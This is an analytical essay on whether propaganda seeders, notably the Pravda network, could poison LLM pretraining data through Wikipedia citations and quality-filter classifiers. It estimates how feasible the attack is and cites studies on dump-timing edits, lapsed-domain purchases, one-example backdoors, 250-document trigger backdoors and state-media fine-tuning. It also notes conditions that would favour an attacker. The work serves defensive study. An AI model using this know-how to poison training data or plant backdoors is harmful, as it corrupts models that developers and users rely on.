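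Wikipedia's edit histories are public, so a researcher could find which account added each link, when, and any discussion that followed. The researcher could then check whether a few accounts added most of the links, and how many of the 1,907 links editors have removed since March 2025. Motive would be harder to establish, since an account that adds twenty links to a regional news site may belong to an agent or to a local enthusiast.

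### Links from other websites

Professional writers have also linked to the network. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, looked for pages outside the network that linked to its articles between July 2024 and July 2025. ISD's *Link by link* (2025) reports 919 websites with such pages. The analysts reviewed one page from each of the 303 websites that published in English.

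They judged that 81% of the pages treated the Pravda article as credible and gave no information about its origins. Another 11% mentioned that it was Russian but not that it belonged to an influence operation, and 3% explained that connection properly. On the remaining 5%, the link was somewhere marginal, such as the comments. More than three quarters of the pages came from sites that mainly publish commentary, and nearly a fifth from news outlets, fact-checkers, universities and non-profits. The pages that treated the network as credible included articles in *The Atlantic*, *Politico* and *Forbes*.

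Only about 5% of the pages belonged to sites linked to the Russian state. Most of the others had no obvious reason to promote the network, and their writers probably found the articles while searching for information about Russia or Ukraine. If editors at established magazines let these links through, many Wikipedia volunteers plausibly added them in good faith too. However, ISD selected only pages that contained a link, so its percentages don't measure how often journalists who come across a Pravda article use it.

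### Which links remain in a dump

Someone selling pills benefits from a link only while people see it. A corpus builder, however, takes a single copy of Wikipedia (a dump), so every link present that day counts equally, no matter how many readers have seen or clicked on it. The table converts the lifespans above into the average number of dumps a link would appear in if dumps were made every 30 days.

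| Type of link | Typical lifespan | Average number of dumps |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy advertisement on a busy article | 93 seconds (mean) | 0.00004 |
| Risky source after classification | 45 days (median) | 1.5 |
| Risky source before classification | 146 days (median) | 4.9 |
| Retracted paper without a warning | 1,344 days (median) | 44.8 |

The researchers measured these lifespans in different ways, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but the differences are too large for this to matter much. Each pharmacy link had about a 1 in 28,000 chance of appearing in a given dump. The retracted papers would have appeared in several years' worth of dumps, even though a public database lists every retraction and a program searches for them.

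A plausible citation therefore survives much better than a crude advertisement. What the footnote contains seems to matter more than how many people visit the article, since the articles that cited retracted papers had many readers. A doubtful link is probably somewhat safer in a little-read article, because fewer editors watch the article and almost nobody clicks on its references. Nobody has measured this directly for planted citations. The spam corpus of West and colleagues contains only links that editors caught, and the retracted papers were mostly honest mistakes.

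Small language editions may be more exposed to planted links. Shi and colleagues cite research by Kharazian and colleagues showing that a few people can gain control of a small edition and let misinformation persist. The Pravda count fits this, since the Bashkir edition had as many links as the much larger French one. But Bashkir and Tatar are languages of Russia, and their editors have more reason to cite Russian regional news than French editors do. The two largest totals were in the Russian and Ukrainian editions, which are not small.

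A link in a non-English edition of Wikipedia may last for years without reaching a reference classifier's training data, since RedPajama took its addresses only from the English edition. If it had repeated this procedure in March 2025, at most 133 of the 1,907 Pravda links could have entered the pool from which it drew positive examples.

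## Whether one citation can change the classifier

A link that survives in the English Wikipedia gives a seeder only a place in the pool of addresses. For one citation to make the seeder's style count as high quality, six things have to happen:

1. The link is in the dump that the corpus builder uses.
2. The builder picks the linked page for the positive set.
3. The page downloads properly and survives cleaning.
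4. The page noticeably changes the classifier's word weights.
5. The change helps the seeder's other pages more than it helps everyone else's.
6. Some of those pages pass the threshold only because of the change.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so the chances multiply. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, used the same reasoning to estimate how often text planted in website comments would reach a training corpus. They found comment sections on 3.4% of crawled pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted in a simulation, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the corpus's filters. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13%. They treated the quality filter as fixed, so their estimate has no equivalent of the last three steps above.

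### Timing an edit to a dump

Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, so Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined whether an attacker could get a bad edit into a Wikipedia dump by making it just before the software copied the article. The English Wikipedia's dumps then began on the 1st and 20th of each month, and the copying was regular enough that the researchers could usually predict when an article would be copied to within about 30 minutes. About 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit they undid. From these figures, the researchers estimated that an attacker could have placed a bad edit in the dumped copy of 6.5% of articles. They considered this estimate conservative, though they also expected rate limits and bans to keep a real attacker below it.

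They repeated the analysis for 35 other languages and found 22 of them easier to target than English. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3% of articles, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict.

The researchers made no edits. They reported the problem to Wikimedia, whose researchers acknowledged it. They also proposed two defences. Wikimedia could copy articles in random order over 24 hours, which they estimated would protect 89.5% of articles. It could also hold each copy back for a day and apply any corrections trusted editors made in the meantime.

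Wikimedia has since changed its dumps, apparently for reasons other than poisoning. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a task in the engineers' public work tracker, records a January 2026 decision to release files from a new system and stop the mid-month dumps. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, the new system was meant to guarantee a level of service and retire old infrastructure. Neither task gives poisoning as a reason. An engineer also wrote that there was no plan to remove the old system's file of current articles, so the change may have halved the number of opportunities for poisoning but done little else about their predictable timing.

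Timing matters less for citations than for vandalism. A plausible footnote can last through several dumps, while an edit that lasts an hour can reach only one, and the seeder doesn't know which dump a builder will choose. The first step is therefore the easiest for a patient seeder, and the calculations below assume that this step has succeeded.

### One address among 38 million

RedPajama's builders downloaded 300,000 pages from a list of 38 million addresses. They did not publish how they chose them, so the following figures only illustrate a uniform draw, in which every address has the same chance. That chance is 300,000 / 38,000,000, or about 0.8%. If a seeder has k links to different pages, the chance that the builder draws at least one of them is

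P = 1 − (1 − 0.0079)ᵏ.

| Links in the dump | Chance of at least one draw | Expected pages drawn | Expected share of the positive set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.008 | 0.000003% |
| 100 | 55% | 0.8 | 0.0003% |
| 133 | 65% | 1.05 | 0.0004% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 7.9 | 0.003% |
| 380,000 | almost certain | 3,000 | 1% |

The third row corresponds to the 133 Pravda links in the English edition, if each led to a different page. A network of that size would probably have placed a page in the positive set, but only about one. A seeder would need about 380,000 links to supply 1% of the sampled pages. Archive.today exceeds that number, with almost 690,000 uses, but few publishers do.

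A larger sample wouldn't help the seeder on average. If the builder draws n pages from M addresses, each link has an n/M chance of selection and each selected page makes up 1/n of the positive set. A link's expected share of the positive set is therefore 1/M, whatever the value of n. For the same reason, it matters little here whether RedPajama's 300,000 training samples were all positive examples or included random pages.

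The size of the pool matters, and it depends on how the builder counts links. *On the Value of Wikipedia as a Gateway to the Web* (2021) analysed a dataset of 63.1 million external links. If a builder drew 300,000 pages from a pool that large, each link would have about a 0.5% chance of being chosen. The same study used a program to identify links to the official websites of articles' subjects and found 506,000, or 0.8% of the total. Official websites would therefore be only a small part of the positive set even if RedPajama's builders took every address they found.

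### Downloading and cleaning the page

The page must still be online when the builder tries to download it. If the builder replaces failed downloads with other pages, each working address has a slightly better chance of being included. For example, if a quarter of the 38 million addresses were dead, that chance would be about 1.05%.

The seeder can also change the page after an editor has checked it. Carlini and colleagues studied this problem in image datasets, which are often lists of web addresses. They compared two downloads of one list, from 2018 and 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. Many of the changes were probably harmless, such as pictures saved in a new format.

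Someone could acquire citations without editing Wikipedia by buying a lapsed domain that articles already cite. Carlini and colleagues showed that buying lapsed domains was a practical way to tamper with image datasets. They bought six, but served no altered images from them. They then checked two image datasets for signs that anyone had used this method maliciously and found none. The closest case was a domain reseller whose site returned an advertisement in place of every image.

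Cleaning should be a minor obstacle for a well-written page. If a seeder's cited pages all contain the same introduction, CCNet might remove it as a repeated paragraph and keep the rest.

### How far one page moves the word weights

Word counts give a rough idea of what a single positive example can do. fastText doesn't calculate its weights from counts, so the following formula is only a stand-in for its training. Suppose that the positive and random sets are the same size and that the weight of word w is

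v(w) = ln( c₊(w) / c₋(w) ),

where c₊(w) is the number of positive pages containing the word and c₋(w) is the number of random pages containing it. Both counts start at 1 to avoid dividing by zero.

If a moderately common word has a positive count of 3,000, one more page raises the count to 3,001 and the weight by ln(3001/3000), or about 0.0003. Nearly every page contains "the", so its count is about 300,000 and its weight rises by only about 0.000003. A word found on no other page, such as an invented brand name, has its count raised from 1 to 2 and its weight by ln 2, or about 0.7.

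The classifier averages weights over the page, which reduces even this larger gain. On a page of 500 words, each use of the brand name adds 0.7/500, or about 0.001, to the log-odds. For a page exactly at RedPajama's threshold, that would raise the score from 0.25 to about 0.2503.

Chance in which pages are sampled affects the weights of most words more than the seeder's page does. If the builder drew a different 300,000 pages from the same list, the number containing a word that now appears on 3,000 of them would typically change by about 55, the square root of 3,000. That would move the word's weight by about 0.018, or 55 times as much as the seeder's page does. Some of this variation cancels out over a whole page, because some words' weights rise while others fall. For a page with 250 different words that vary independently, the average weight would typically change by about 0.001, more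 than three times the 0.0003 change caused by the seeder's page.

Actual training differs from the stand-in in several ways. In the simplest method for a linear classifier, each positive page changes the weight of every word on it by

Δv(w) = η · (1 − s) · n(w) / N,

where s is the page's current score, n(w) is the number of times the word occurs, N is the length of the page, and η is the learning rate, a small number that the developer sets. fastText divides a similar adjustment between its word vectors and its matrix. The factor 1 − s means that the classifier learns little from a page it already scores highly. A page scoring 0.9 changes the weights less than a seventh as much as a page of the same length scoring 0.25.

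A seeder gains little by citing a page that reads like a news report, because such pages probably pass the filter already and adding one to the positive set changes the classifier almost not at all. An unusual page changes it more, but much of that change affects only how it treats words that few other pages use.

Rare words may not get a weight, because developers can limit the dictionary. *Language-agnostic Topic Classification for Wikipedia* (2021) trained fastText on lists of links instead of words. The links pointed to about 18.0 million distinct items, and the final model kept 4.1 million of them, presumably the more common ones. Such a dictionary might not include a brand name that appears on a single page.

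The stand-in could also underestimate the effect. Because fastText averages weights instead of adding them, training may make the weights much larger than the logarithms above to separate the two sets. If every change were 100 times larger, the moderately common word would gain 0.03, and a page made up entirely of such words would go from 0.25 to about 0.256. Each use of an invented name that got into the dictionary would then add about 0.14 to the log-odds of a 500-word page, so one use would raise the score from 0.25 to about 0.28. The conclusion that one page has little effect is therefore much safer for a general writing style than for a rare name.

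### Random examples can cancel the gain

Even a noticeable change in the weights might not favour the seeder. If the cited page is written like a news report, it slightly raises the weights of words such as "said" and "Tuesday", which helps every newspaper as much as the seeder. If it raises the weight of a brand name, critical reviews and news of the company's lawsuits also score higher.

The seeder's other pages can also end up in the negative set, because they must be in Common Crawl to influence a language model and builders draw their random negative examples from the same crawl. If a builder uses 300,000 random pages from a crawl of 2.16 billion, the size of the October 2026 crawl, each page has about a 0.014% chance of becoming a negative example. A seeder with 10,000 pages in the crawl can expect 1.4 of them in the negative set, compared with 0.008 pages in the positive set from one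 citation.

Under these assumptions, a seeder with one citation and more than about 57 crawled pages contributes more negative examples than positive ones on average. With 133 citations, the break-even point is about 7,600 pages. Mass publishing therefore counteracts the citation by making the classifier slightly more likely to treat the seeder's vocabulary as typical of random web pages. The actual balance depends on how many random examples the builder uses.

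### Which pages would cross the threshold

A higher score changes the outcome only for pages just below the threshold, since pages above it would have passed anyway and pages far below it still fail. Scores from Lucy and colleagues' own reference classifier give a rough estimate of how many pages are that close. The middle 80% of their pages scored between 0.0025 and 0.383, or about −6.0 to −0.5 in log-odds. If those pages were spread evenly across that log-odds range, each interval of 0.1 would contain about 1.5% of all pages.

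The table applies this to the seeder's other pages, each 500 words long. It ignores the negative set and generously assumes that every word except the brand name gains as much as the moderately common word above.

| Change to the positive set | Rise in the page's log-odds | New score of a page at 0.25 | Seeder's pages that would cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| One page with no rare words | 0.0003 | 0.2501 | 0.005% |
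| One page, brand name used once on each other page | 0.002 | 0.2503 | 0.02% |
| One page, brand name used ten times on each other page | 0.014 | 0.253 | 0.2% |
| 3,000 pages that double the counts of a fifth of the words | 0.14 | 0.277 | 2% |

If the builder drew the cited page, a seeder with 10,000 other pages would gain about half a page in the first case and 21 pages in the third. The chance of a draw is 0.8%, so the expected gains are 0.004 and 0.16 pages. If the true weight changes were 100 times larger, the expected gain in the first case would still be only 0.4 pages.

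Even these small gains depend on a fixed threshold. If a change in the weights raised every page's score equally, a builder aiming for a corpus of a certain size, as RedPajama's builders were, would raise the threshold to match. The seeder would then benefit only if their pages' scores rose above those of other people's pages.

Changing the page itself is far more effective than changing the classifier with one citation. When Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, between 5% and 7% of the pages moved above the threshold, depending on which educational classifier scored them. The classifiers and their training data stayed the same. The effect is about a thousand times the first figure in the table, although the two figures come from different kinds of filter.

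### Poisoned spam filters and a proof about single examples

A proof by Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) seems to contradict this arithmetic. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* shows that a single training example can plant a backdoor in a linear classifier. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains a certain trigger. The attacker doesn't need to see the other training examples.

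The proof requires an extreme example. Inputs to the classifier are lists of numbers, which have a length and a direction, like arrows. The attacker picks a random direction, which in a space with many dimensions is nearly at right angles to most of the data, and places an example there with length

r > ½ ( nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C) ).

Here n is the number of ordinary examples, R is the maximum length of an ordinary example, τ is a limit on how closely the ordinary examples align with the chosen direction, and C determines how heavily training penalises mistakes. With 600,000 ordinary examples and a τ of 0.01, the planted example must be more than 6,000 times as long as the longest ordinary one. A web page's vector can't be that long in fastText, because it is an average of word vectors and so is never longer than the longest of them.

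The formula gives a length that is sufficient but may not be necessary, and Peinemann and colleagues found that far shorter examples worked on real datasets, including a spam dataset. The required length also stops growing with n if τ is zero, meaning that no ordinary example points even slightly in the attacker's direction. An invented word that appears on no other page comes close to that case, which is consistent with the word-count estimate, where rare words were the weak point. But the backdoor only affects later inputs to which the attacker adds a strong enough trigger. In an averaging classifier, that would mean repeating the invented word until it outweighed the rest of the page, and rules against repetitive text would probably remove such pages. The proof covers a different training objective from fastText's, and the researchers did not study whether a defender could detect the planted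 example.

Email spam filters are a closer comparison, since many also work from word counts and keep learning from new messages. SpamBayes, for example, scores each word by how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, describes two attacks on its training data. In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends messages containing a huge range of ordinary words. After training on these messages as spam, the filter gives those words higher spam scores and starts to block legitimate mail. In a focused attack, the attacker knows some of the words in a particular email and uses them to get that email blocked.

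These attacks worked with little knowledge of the filter and limited access to its training data, according to *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025). A defence called "reject on negative impact" (RONI) stopped the dictionary attack completely by excluding training messages that made the filter less accurate. Focused attacks were harder to stop because the attacker knows more about the target.

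Attackers can poison word-count classifiers, but they usually need many more examples than one citation would provide. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2018) trained a filter on 8,000 legitimate emails and 7,977 spam emails, then added up to 100,000 attack emails, more than 12 for every genuine spam email. The filter lost accuracy faster when the attack emails used only words more common in legitimate mail. A spammer can send that many messages directly to a filter that learns from incoming mail, but a seeder has to get each page past Wikipedia's editors, and the page must then be picked in a draw that leaves out more than 99% of addresses.

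A seeder also has a different aim from a dictionary attacker, who tries to make a spam filter useless by making it misclassify almost everything. The seeder wants the quality filter to keep working normally but favour one group of pages, which is closer to a focused attack.

### No published test on a quality filter

There appears to be no published experiment on poisoning the positive examples used to train a quality filter, with Wikipedia citations or anything else. The closest studies test whether harmful text can pass a filter that is already trained. *DataComp-LM*'s classifier rated 42.6% of the text from Poison Fountain, a project that distributes material meant to damage AI models, above its threshold. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that the same classifier passed only 11.2% of ordinary English pages from the raw crawl. The texts planted in *Winter Soldier* (2025) were less natural,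 and a quality classifier from NVIDIA rated all of them as low quality.

*High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) studies a later stage, when developers select fine-tuning examples. Selecting by quality removed some malicious examples, but others remained and still weakened the model's safety training. None of these three studies changed what a filter had learned to prefer. Other researchers have poisoned language models directly, sometimes with only about 250 documents, but that number is weak evidence of how many examples it takes to shift a linear filter.

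### When citations would matter more

The estimates above depend on a very large pool of links, and most Wikipedia editions have a much smaller one. Suppose an edition contains 200,000 links and a builder downloads every page that still works. Each citation would have 190 times the expected influence of one in RedPajama's pool, and about 2,000 links would supply 1% of the positive set. A seeder could also time edits more easily in many smaller editions. This case is hypothetical for RedPajama, because its classifiers for other languages were trained on Wikipedia articles, not cited pages.

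The effect would also be stronger if many cited pages shared a template, such as the player profiles on a sports statistics site. Suppose Wikipedia has 40,000 links to different profiles. A uniform draw from RedPajama's pool would include about 316 of them, all pushing the same words in the same direction. A word such as "appearances", if it was already on 3,000 other positive pages, would gain about 0.1, which is 300 times the gain from one page. The site's owner might not have intended this, since editors would have added the links for the statistics. CCNet removes repeated paragraphs, but that would reduce the effect only where whole blocks of text were identical.

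Capping the number of pages from each site would prevent most of this. With a cap of ten profiles, the gain falls from 0.1 to 0.003. RedPajama does not mention such a cap. Drawing evenly across sites, however, favours small ones. If the 38 million addresses belonged to two million sites and the builder took one page from each of 300,000 sites, a site with a single citation would have a 15% chance of selection instead of 0.8%. A seeder could then benefit from spreading citations over many domains.

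The effect of one citation also depends on the classifier's features. RedPajama's classifier used single words, while *DataComp-LM* also tried pairs of neighbouring words. Most words on a page are common, but many of its pairs are not, so using pairs would give each page more features that few other pages share. A seeder who repeated the same slogans across many pages might therefore gain more from a citation if the classifier used pairs, though the *DataComp-LM* classifiers did not use cited pages as examples.

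A single citation would have the most effect in a pipeline with no classifier at this point. A builder could use Wikipedia's citations as an allow-list and admit every page of every cited site. The second, fourth and fifth steps would then disappear, and the sixth would become a check of the site's address. One link to a site with 10,000 pages could let in all 10,000, subject to the other filters. No documented pipeline is known to work this way. A list of individual pages would be much safer than a list of sites, because it would admit only the pages that editors had cited.

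### An experiment on the positive set

Researchers could test the estimates without editing Wikipedia or publishing anything. They would start with RedPajama's recipe, using equal numbers of random and cited pages. They would also need several thousand pages from an invented publisher with a recognisable style, and similar pages on the same subjects in other styles for comparison.

The researchers would first train the classifier many times on the original data, changing only the random starting values and the sample of pages, to measure how much scores vary without interference. They would then replace 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 3,000 of the positive pages with pages from the invented publisher, retraining each time. fastText is fast enough to make hundreds of such runs practical.

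After each run, researchers would score the publisher's remaining pages and the comparison pages, setting the threshold to keep the same share of the crawl each time. The main result would be the publisher's net gain in passing pages, compared with the net gain for the comparison pages. Further runs could add invented names, shared templates or word pairs, use a smaller positive set, or put some of the publisher's pages among the random examples.

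If the word-count estimates are roughly right, replacing one page should not change the publisher's scores by more than they normally vary between runs. If a single replacement clearly raised those scores, individual pages would have far more influence on fastText than the counts suggest.

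## Passing the filter without a citation, and what admission does to a model

One Wikipedia citation barely changes how a reference classifier scores pages, but a seeder can write a page that scores well without changing the classifier. A page with the vocabulary of an ordinary news report can pass the filter even if no Wikipedia article links to it.

Large publishers get text into training corpora without any strategy for getting cited on Wikipedia. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched for state media in FineWeb, the larger Hugging Face corpus from which FineWeb-Edu is drawn. They found 8.26 million English pages from Russian outlets that their media database classed as government-controlled. State media from all countries made up 0.19% to 0.6% of the English pages, depending on the date of the crawl. Some of the pages are repeats, because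 FineWeb's builders removed duplicates within each crawl but not across crawls.

FineWeb's builders filtered pages with rules, so these numbers don't measure how the same pages would score on a reference classifier. They would probably score well, since such classifiers favour news regardless of who owns the site. Among the English state media pages in the crawl, the share from outlets without editorial independence also rose, from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp rise since late 2024 to publishers opting out of web crawlers, which independent broadcasters did far more often than state-controlled ones.

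A developer who objects to this material needs to filter by content or source. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian-language pages by topic and cites the Pravda network as part of the reason.

### What a Wikipedia-style rewrite does to a page's score

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz measured how much a page's score depends on its presentation. They drew 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and had a language model rewrite each one in the style of a Wikipedia article. They told the model to keep all the facts, add none and stay close to the original length. They then scored both versions with three educational classifiers, one from FineWeb-Edu and two from NVIDIA. Scores usually fall between 0 and 5, and FineWeb-Edu's standard threshold is 3.

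| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Rise | Pages that newly reach 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 0.30 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | 0.43 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 0.41 | 5% |

The percentages come from the body of the paper. The abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Most pages failed in both versions, as the low averages suggest. The three results are not fully independent, because all three classifiers build on the same 110-million-parameter language model.

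Some pages' scores rose sharply. A blogger's notes on a cup of chocolate tea rose from 0.52 to 2.76, and a post inviting readers to reply to a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79. A lesson plan on binary code, which already scored 4.17, fell slightly to 4.15. In a second test, the researchers used FineWeb-Edu's classifier to score 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas. The average score rose in every area, though science pages remained among the highest-scoring.

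Some of the increase may be deserved. The instructions for FineWeb-Edu's grading model reward coherent, well-organised writing, and a rewrite can make a messy page easier to follow. The rewriting model may also have changed some content, since Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that its output must contain some inaccuracies. Neither explanation fits the tea review well. The rewritten review contains much the same tasting notes, and it's hard to see why they would be so much more useful in a school.

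The experiment doesn't show that Wikipedia's style in particular caused the increase, because the researchers didn't test other rewrites, such as a news report or a plain tidying of the original. The classifiers may respond to any orderly prose from a language model.

To find the source of the problem, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked master's students to grade 100 documents by the same criteria as the language model, with three students grading each document. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B, which is closely related to the model whose grades FineWeb-Edu's classifier was trained to predict. They conclude that much of the problem starts with the language model's grades.

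The gap alone is not enough to support that conclusion. The researchers picked documents whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so 0.77 may not be typical of web pages. A grader that scores every page too high by the same amount would also do little harm, because a builder could raise the threshold. To show that the language model is biased towards a style, people would have to grade the original and rewritten versions of the same pages, and their scores would have to differ less than the model's.

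### Whether the reference classifier would respond in the same way

None of the three classifiers was a reference classifier. But the scoring formula gives one reason to expect a similar effect, since replacing low-weight words with higher-weight ones always raises the average. Suppose a 500-word page has an average word weight of −1.5, which gives it a score of 0.18. To reach RedPajama's threshold of 0.25, the average has to rise to −1.1, so the sum of the weights has to rise by about 200. If each replacement raised a word's weight by 2, changing 100 words would be enough, and a thorough rewrite could easily change that many.

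Blogs and other chatty pages would probably gain the most from an encyclopedic rewrite, because it tends to remove words such as "like" and "love". A furniture shop's page would gain less if the rewrite kept all its facts, because the product and material names would remain.

There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect than the educational classifiers showed. A reference classifier favors a style slightly different from Wikipedia's own. RedPajama's version ignores word order, so it can't respond to a clearer structure, whereas the educational classifiers use a language model that reads words in context and may well do so.

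A Wikipedia-style rewrite would probably raise many pages' scores on a reference classifier, and a news-style rewrite might raise them more. The size of either effect is unknown, but researchers could measure both by running RedPajama's classifier on the original pages and on rewrites in each style.

### Russian and Chinese propaganda in Common Crawl

Passing a filter helps a seeder only if the text then affects a model. In *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, DFRLab looks for propaganda in Common Crawl's archive and in the output of a model that Meta trained partly on web text.

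Common Crawl held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site publishes a list of its pages that crawlers can follow, which made it easier to archive. The 40,000 pages would make up only about 0.002% of a single crawl the size of the one from October 2026. According to DFRLab, the material will almost certainly skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy.

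The analysts could not test that prediction because their model's training data ends in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles. They used the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had not tuned for conversation and which is one of the largest models with public weights.

They instead gave the model the openings of older, known articles and checked whether it produced the rest. One article, published in January 2023 by the Russian state broadcaster RT, repeated a false claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model completed it almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year.

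The same test failed with RRN, a site belonging to Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian influence campaign. Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 RRN pages during 2023, but the analysts could not get the model to reproduce any of them.

Some text is lost before any quality filter could reject it. Glassbridge is a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names. Many of its websites load their articles with a script after the page opens. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts, so it archived those pages without the article text. Press releases on the same websites didn't depend on scripts, and the model reproduced one, an announcement of a Chinese state television documentary about the Iraq War, almost exactly.

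### Why the audit can't identify the filter

Between Common Crawl's capture of a page and DFRLab's test, Meta removed duplicates, applied filters and scored pages for quality. It then trained the model, which memorised only some of its training text. The analysts could observe only the archive and the model's output.

The failure with RRN could therefore mean that Meta blocked the site's address, that a quality classifier rejected its pages, or that the pages entered the training data without leaving a trace this test could detect. Models are much more likely to memorise text that is repeated many times, so the test could easily miss an RRN article that appeared once or twice. Such an article might still have slightly influenced the model's answers.

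The success with RT is ambiguous too. Other websites may have copied the article, so the model could have learned it without Meta admitting the page from RT's site. DFRLab thinks the 17 archived copies probably explain why the model memorized it. But Meta removed duplicates, which may have left only a few of those copies, or one.

Meta hasn't said whether it used a reference classifier to build Llama 3's final corpus, so the RT article might have passed one or never gone through one.

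Researchers could test this more directly by looking up the pages from RT and RRN in RedPajama-V2, an open corpus, and comparing their reference classifier scores. If most pages from both sites scored above 0.25, the reference classifier alone could not explain the difference in what Llama reproduced, whatever Meta did.

Word-for-word recall is also a poor measure of influence. A model that can complete an article from its first sentence has stored the text, but may still describe the article's claim as false when asked about it.

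### What 250 planted documents can do

DFRLab supports its warning with a paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, which it summarises as showing that 250 malicious documents can compromise a large model's answers. The paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), studied a narrower attack, in which a planted backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever a particular trigger phrase appeared.

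The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained the trigger followed by random tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

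Earlier work assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which becomes harder as corpora grow. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for instance, poisoned 0.1% of the training data. At that rate, poisoning the 13-billion-parameter model would have taken about 600 times as many tokens as Souly and colleagues used.

A trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else in the corpus, so the model doesn't learn a different response to it from other text. For a similar reason, the small influence that a single cited page has on a reference classifier comes mostly from its rare words. A seeder who wants to use propaganda to change how a model describes the war in Ukraine, however, has to compete with millions of other pages about it. The experiment doesn't show how many documents that would take.

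It also leaves out two obstacles a real attacker would face. The researchers put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, without passing them through a quality filter. Documents that end in hundreds of random tokens seem likely to fail many filters. The researchers also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the tuning that turns a base model into a chatbot. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* had found that a gibberish backdoor could survive such tuning, but with the much larger share of poisoned data. In a related experiment by Souly and colleagues, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text.

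### Ordinary text that changes a model's answers

State news is a better guide than gibberish to what someone planting ordinary articles might achieve. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared Chinese state-coordinated news with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus drawn from web crawls. They found long shared passages in more than 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains, which shows how widely an article's text can spread beyond its original publisher.

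The researchers then trained Llama 2 13B further on news articles that the Chinese government had scripted. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model on unscripted state-controlled news about the same subjects and on random Chinese web pages. Every copy then received standard English-language tuning. The copy trained on 6,400 scripted articles answered questions in Chinese more favourably to China's government than the original model did almost 80% of the time.

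The other two sets of text also made the answers more favourable, but less so, so part of the change came from training on Chinese text of any kind and part from the scripted articles. The change did not require a trigger phrase.

The conditions still favoured a large effect. Llama 2's earlier training had included relatively little Chinese text, so there was little to offset the new articles. The researchers also added the articles in one block after the main training, whereas a seeder's pages would be scattered through trillions of tokens. The result shows that ordinary articles can shift a model's answers, but not how many a seeder would need in a normal corpus.

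### Pravda links in chatbots' answers

Chatbots can also repeat propaganda that was never in their training data, because many of them search the web before they answer. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting answers that mentioned a claim only to identify it as disinformation. They also ran their own test.

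They put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from Manchester and Bern, repeating each question four times in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Almost all the links came from Copilot. Only four of the 34 answers with Pravda links used them to support a false claim, and most of the rest warned that the claim was unverified or disputed.

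The links appeared in answers to narrow questions that closely matched particular Pravda stories, such as detailed claims about laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to data voids, subjects on which few reliable sources exist. A chatbot that searches for such a subject may find little except the Pravda article. The researchers argue that deliberate manipulation of the models would have produced links across a wider range of questions.

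This explanation fits the links better than it fits the false claims. At least 17 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim did not use a Pravda link as evidence. Gemini supported false claims most often, although Copilot produced nearly all the links. The false answers could have come from other websites, training data or the models' tendency to make things up, and the test could not separate these causes.

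A seeder's articles could still influence a model through training even if links are concentrated on obscure subjects. The articles should affect training most where little other text covers the subject, for much the same reason that they appear in search results there. To test the effect of the training data alone, researchers would have to turn off web search and compare models trained with and without the Pravda articles.

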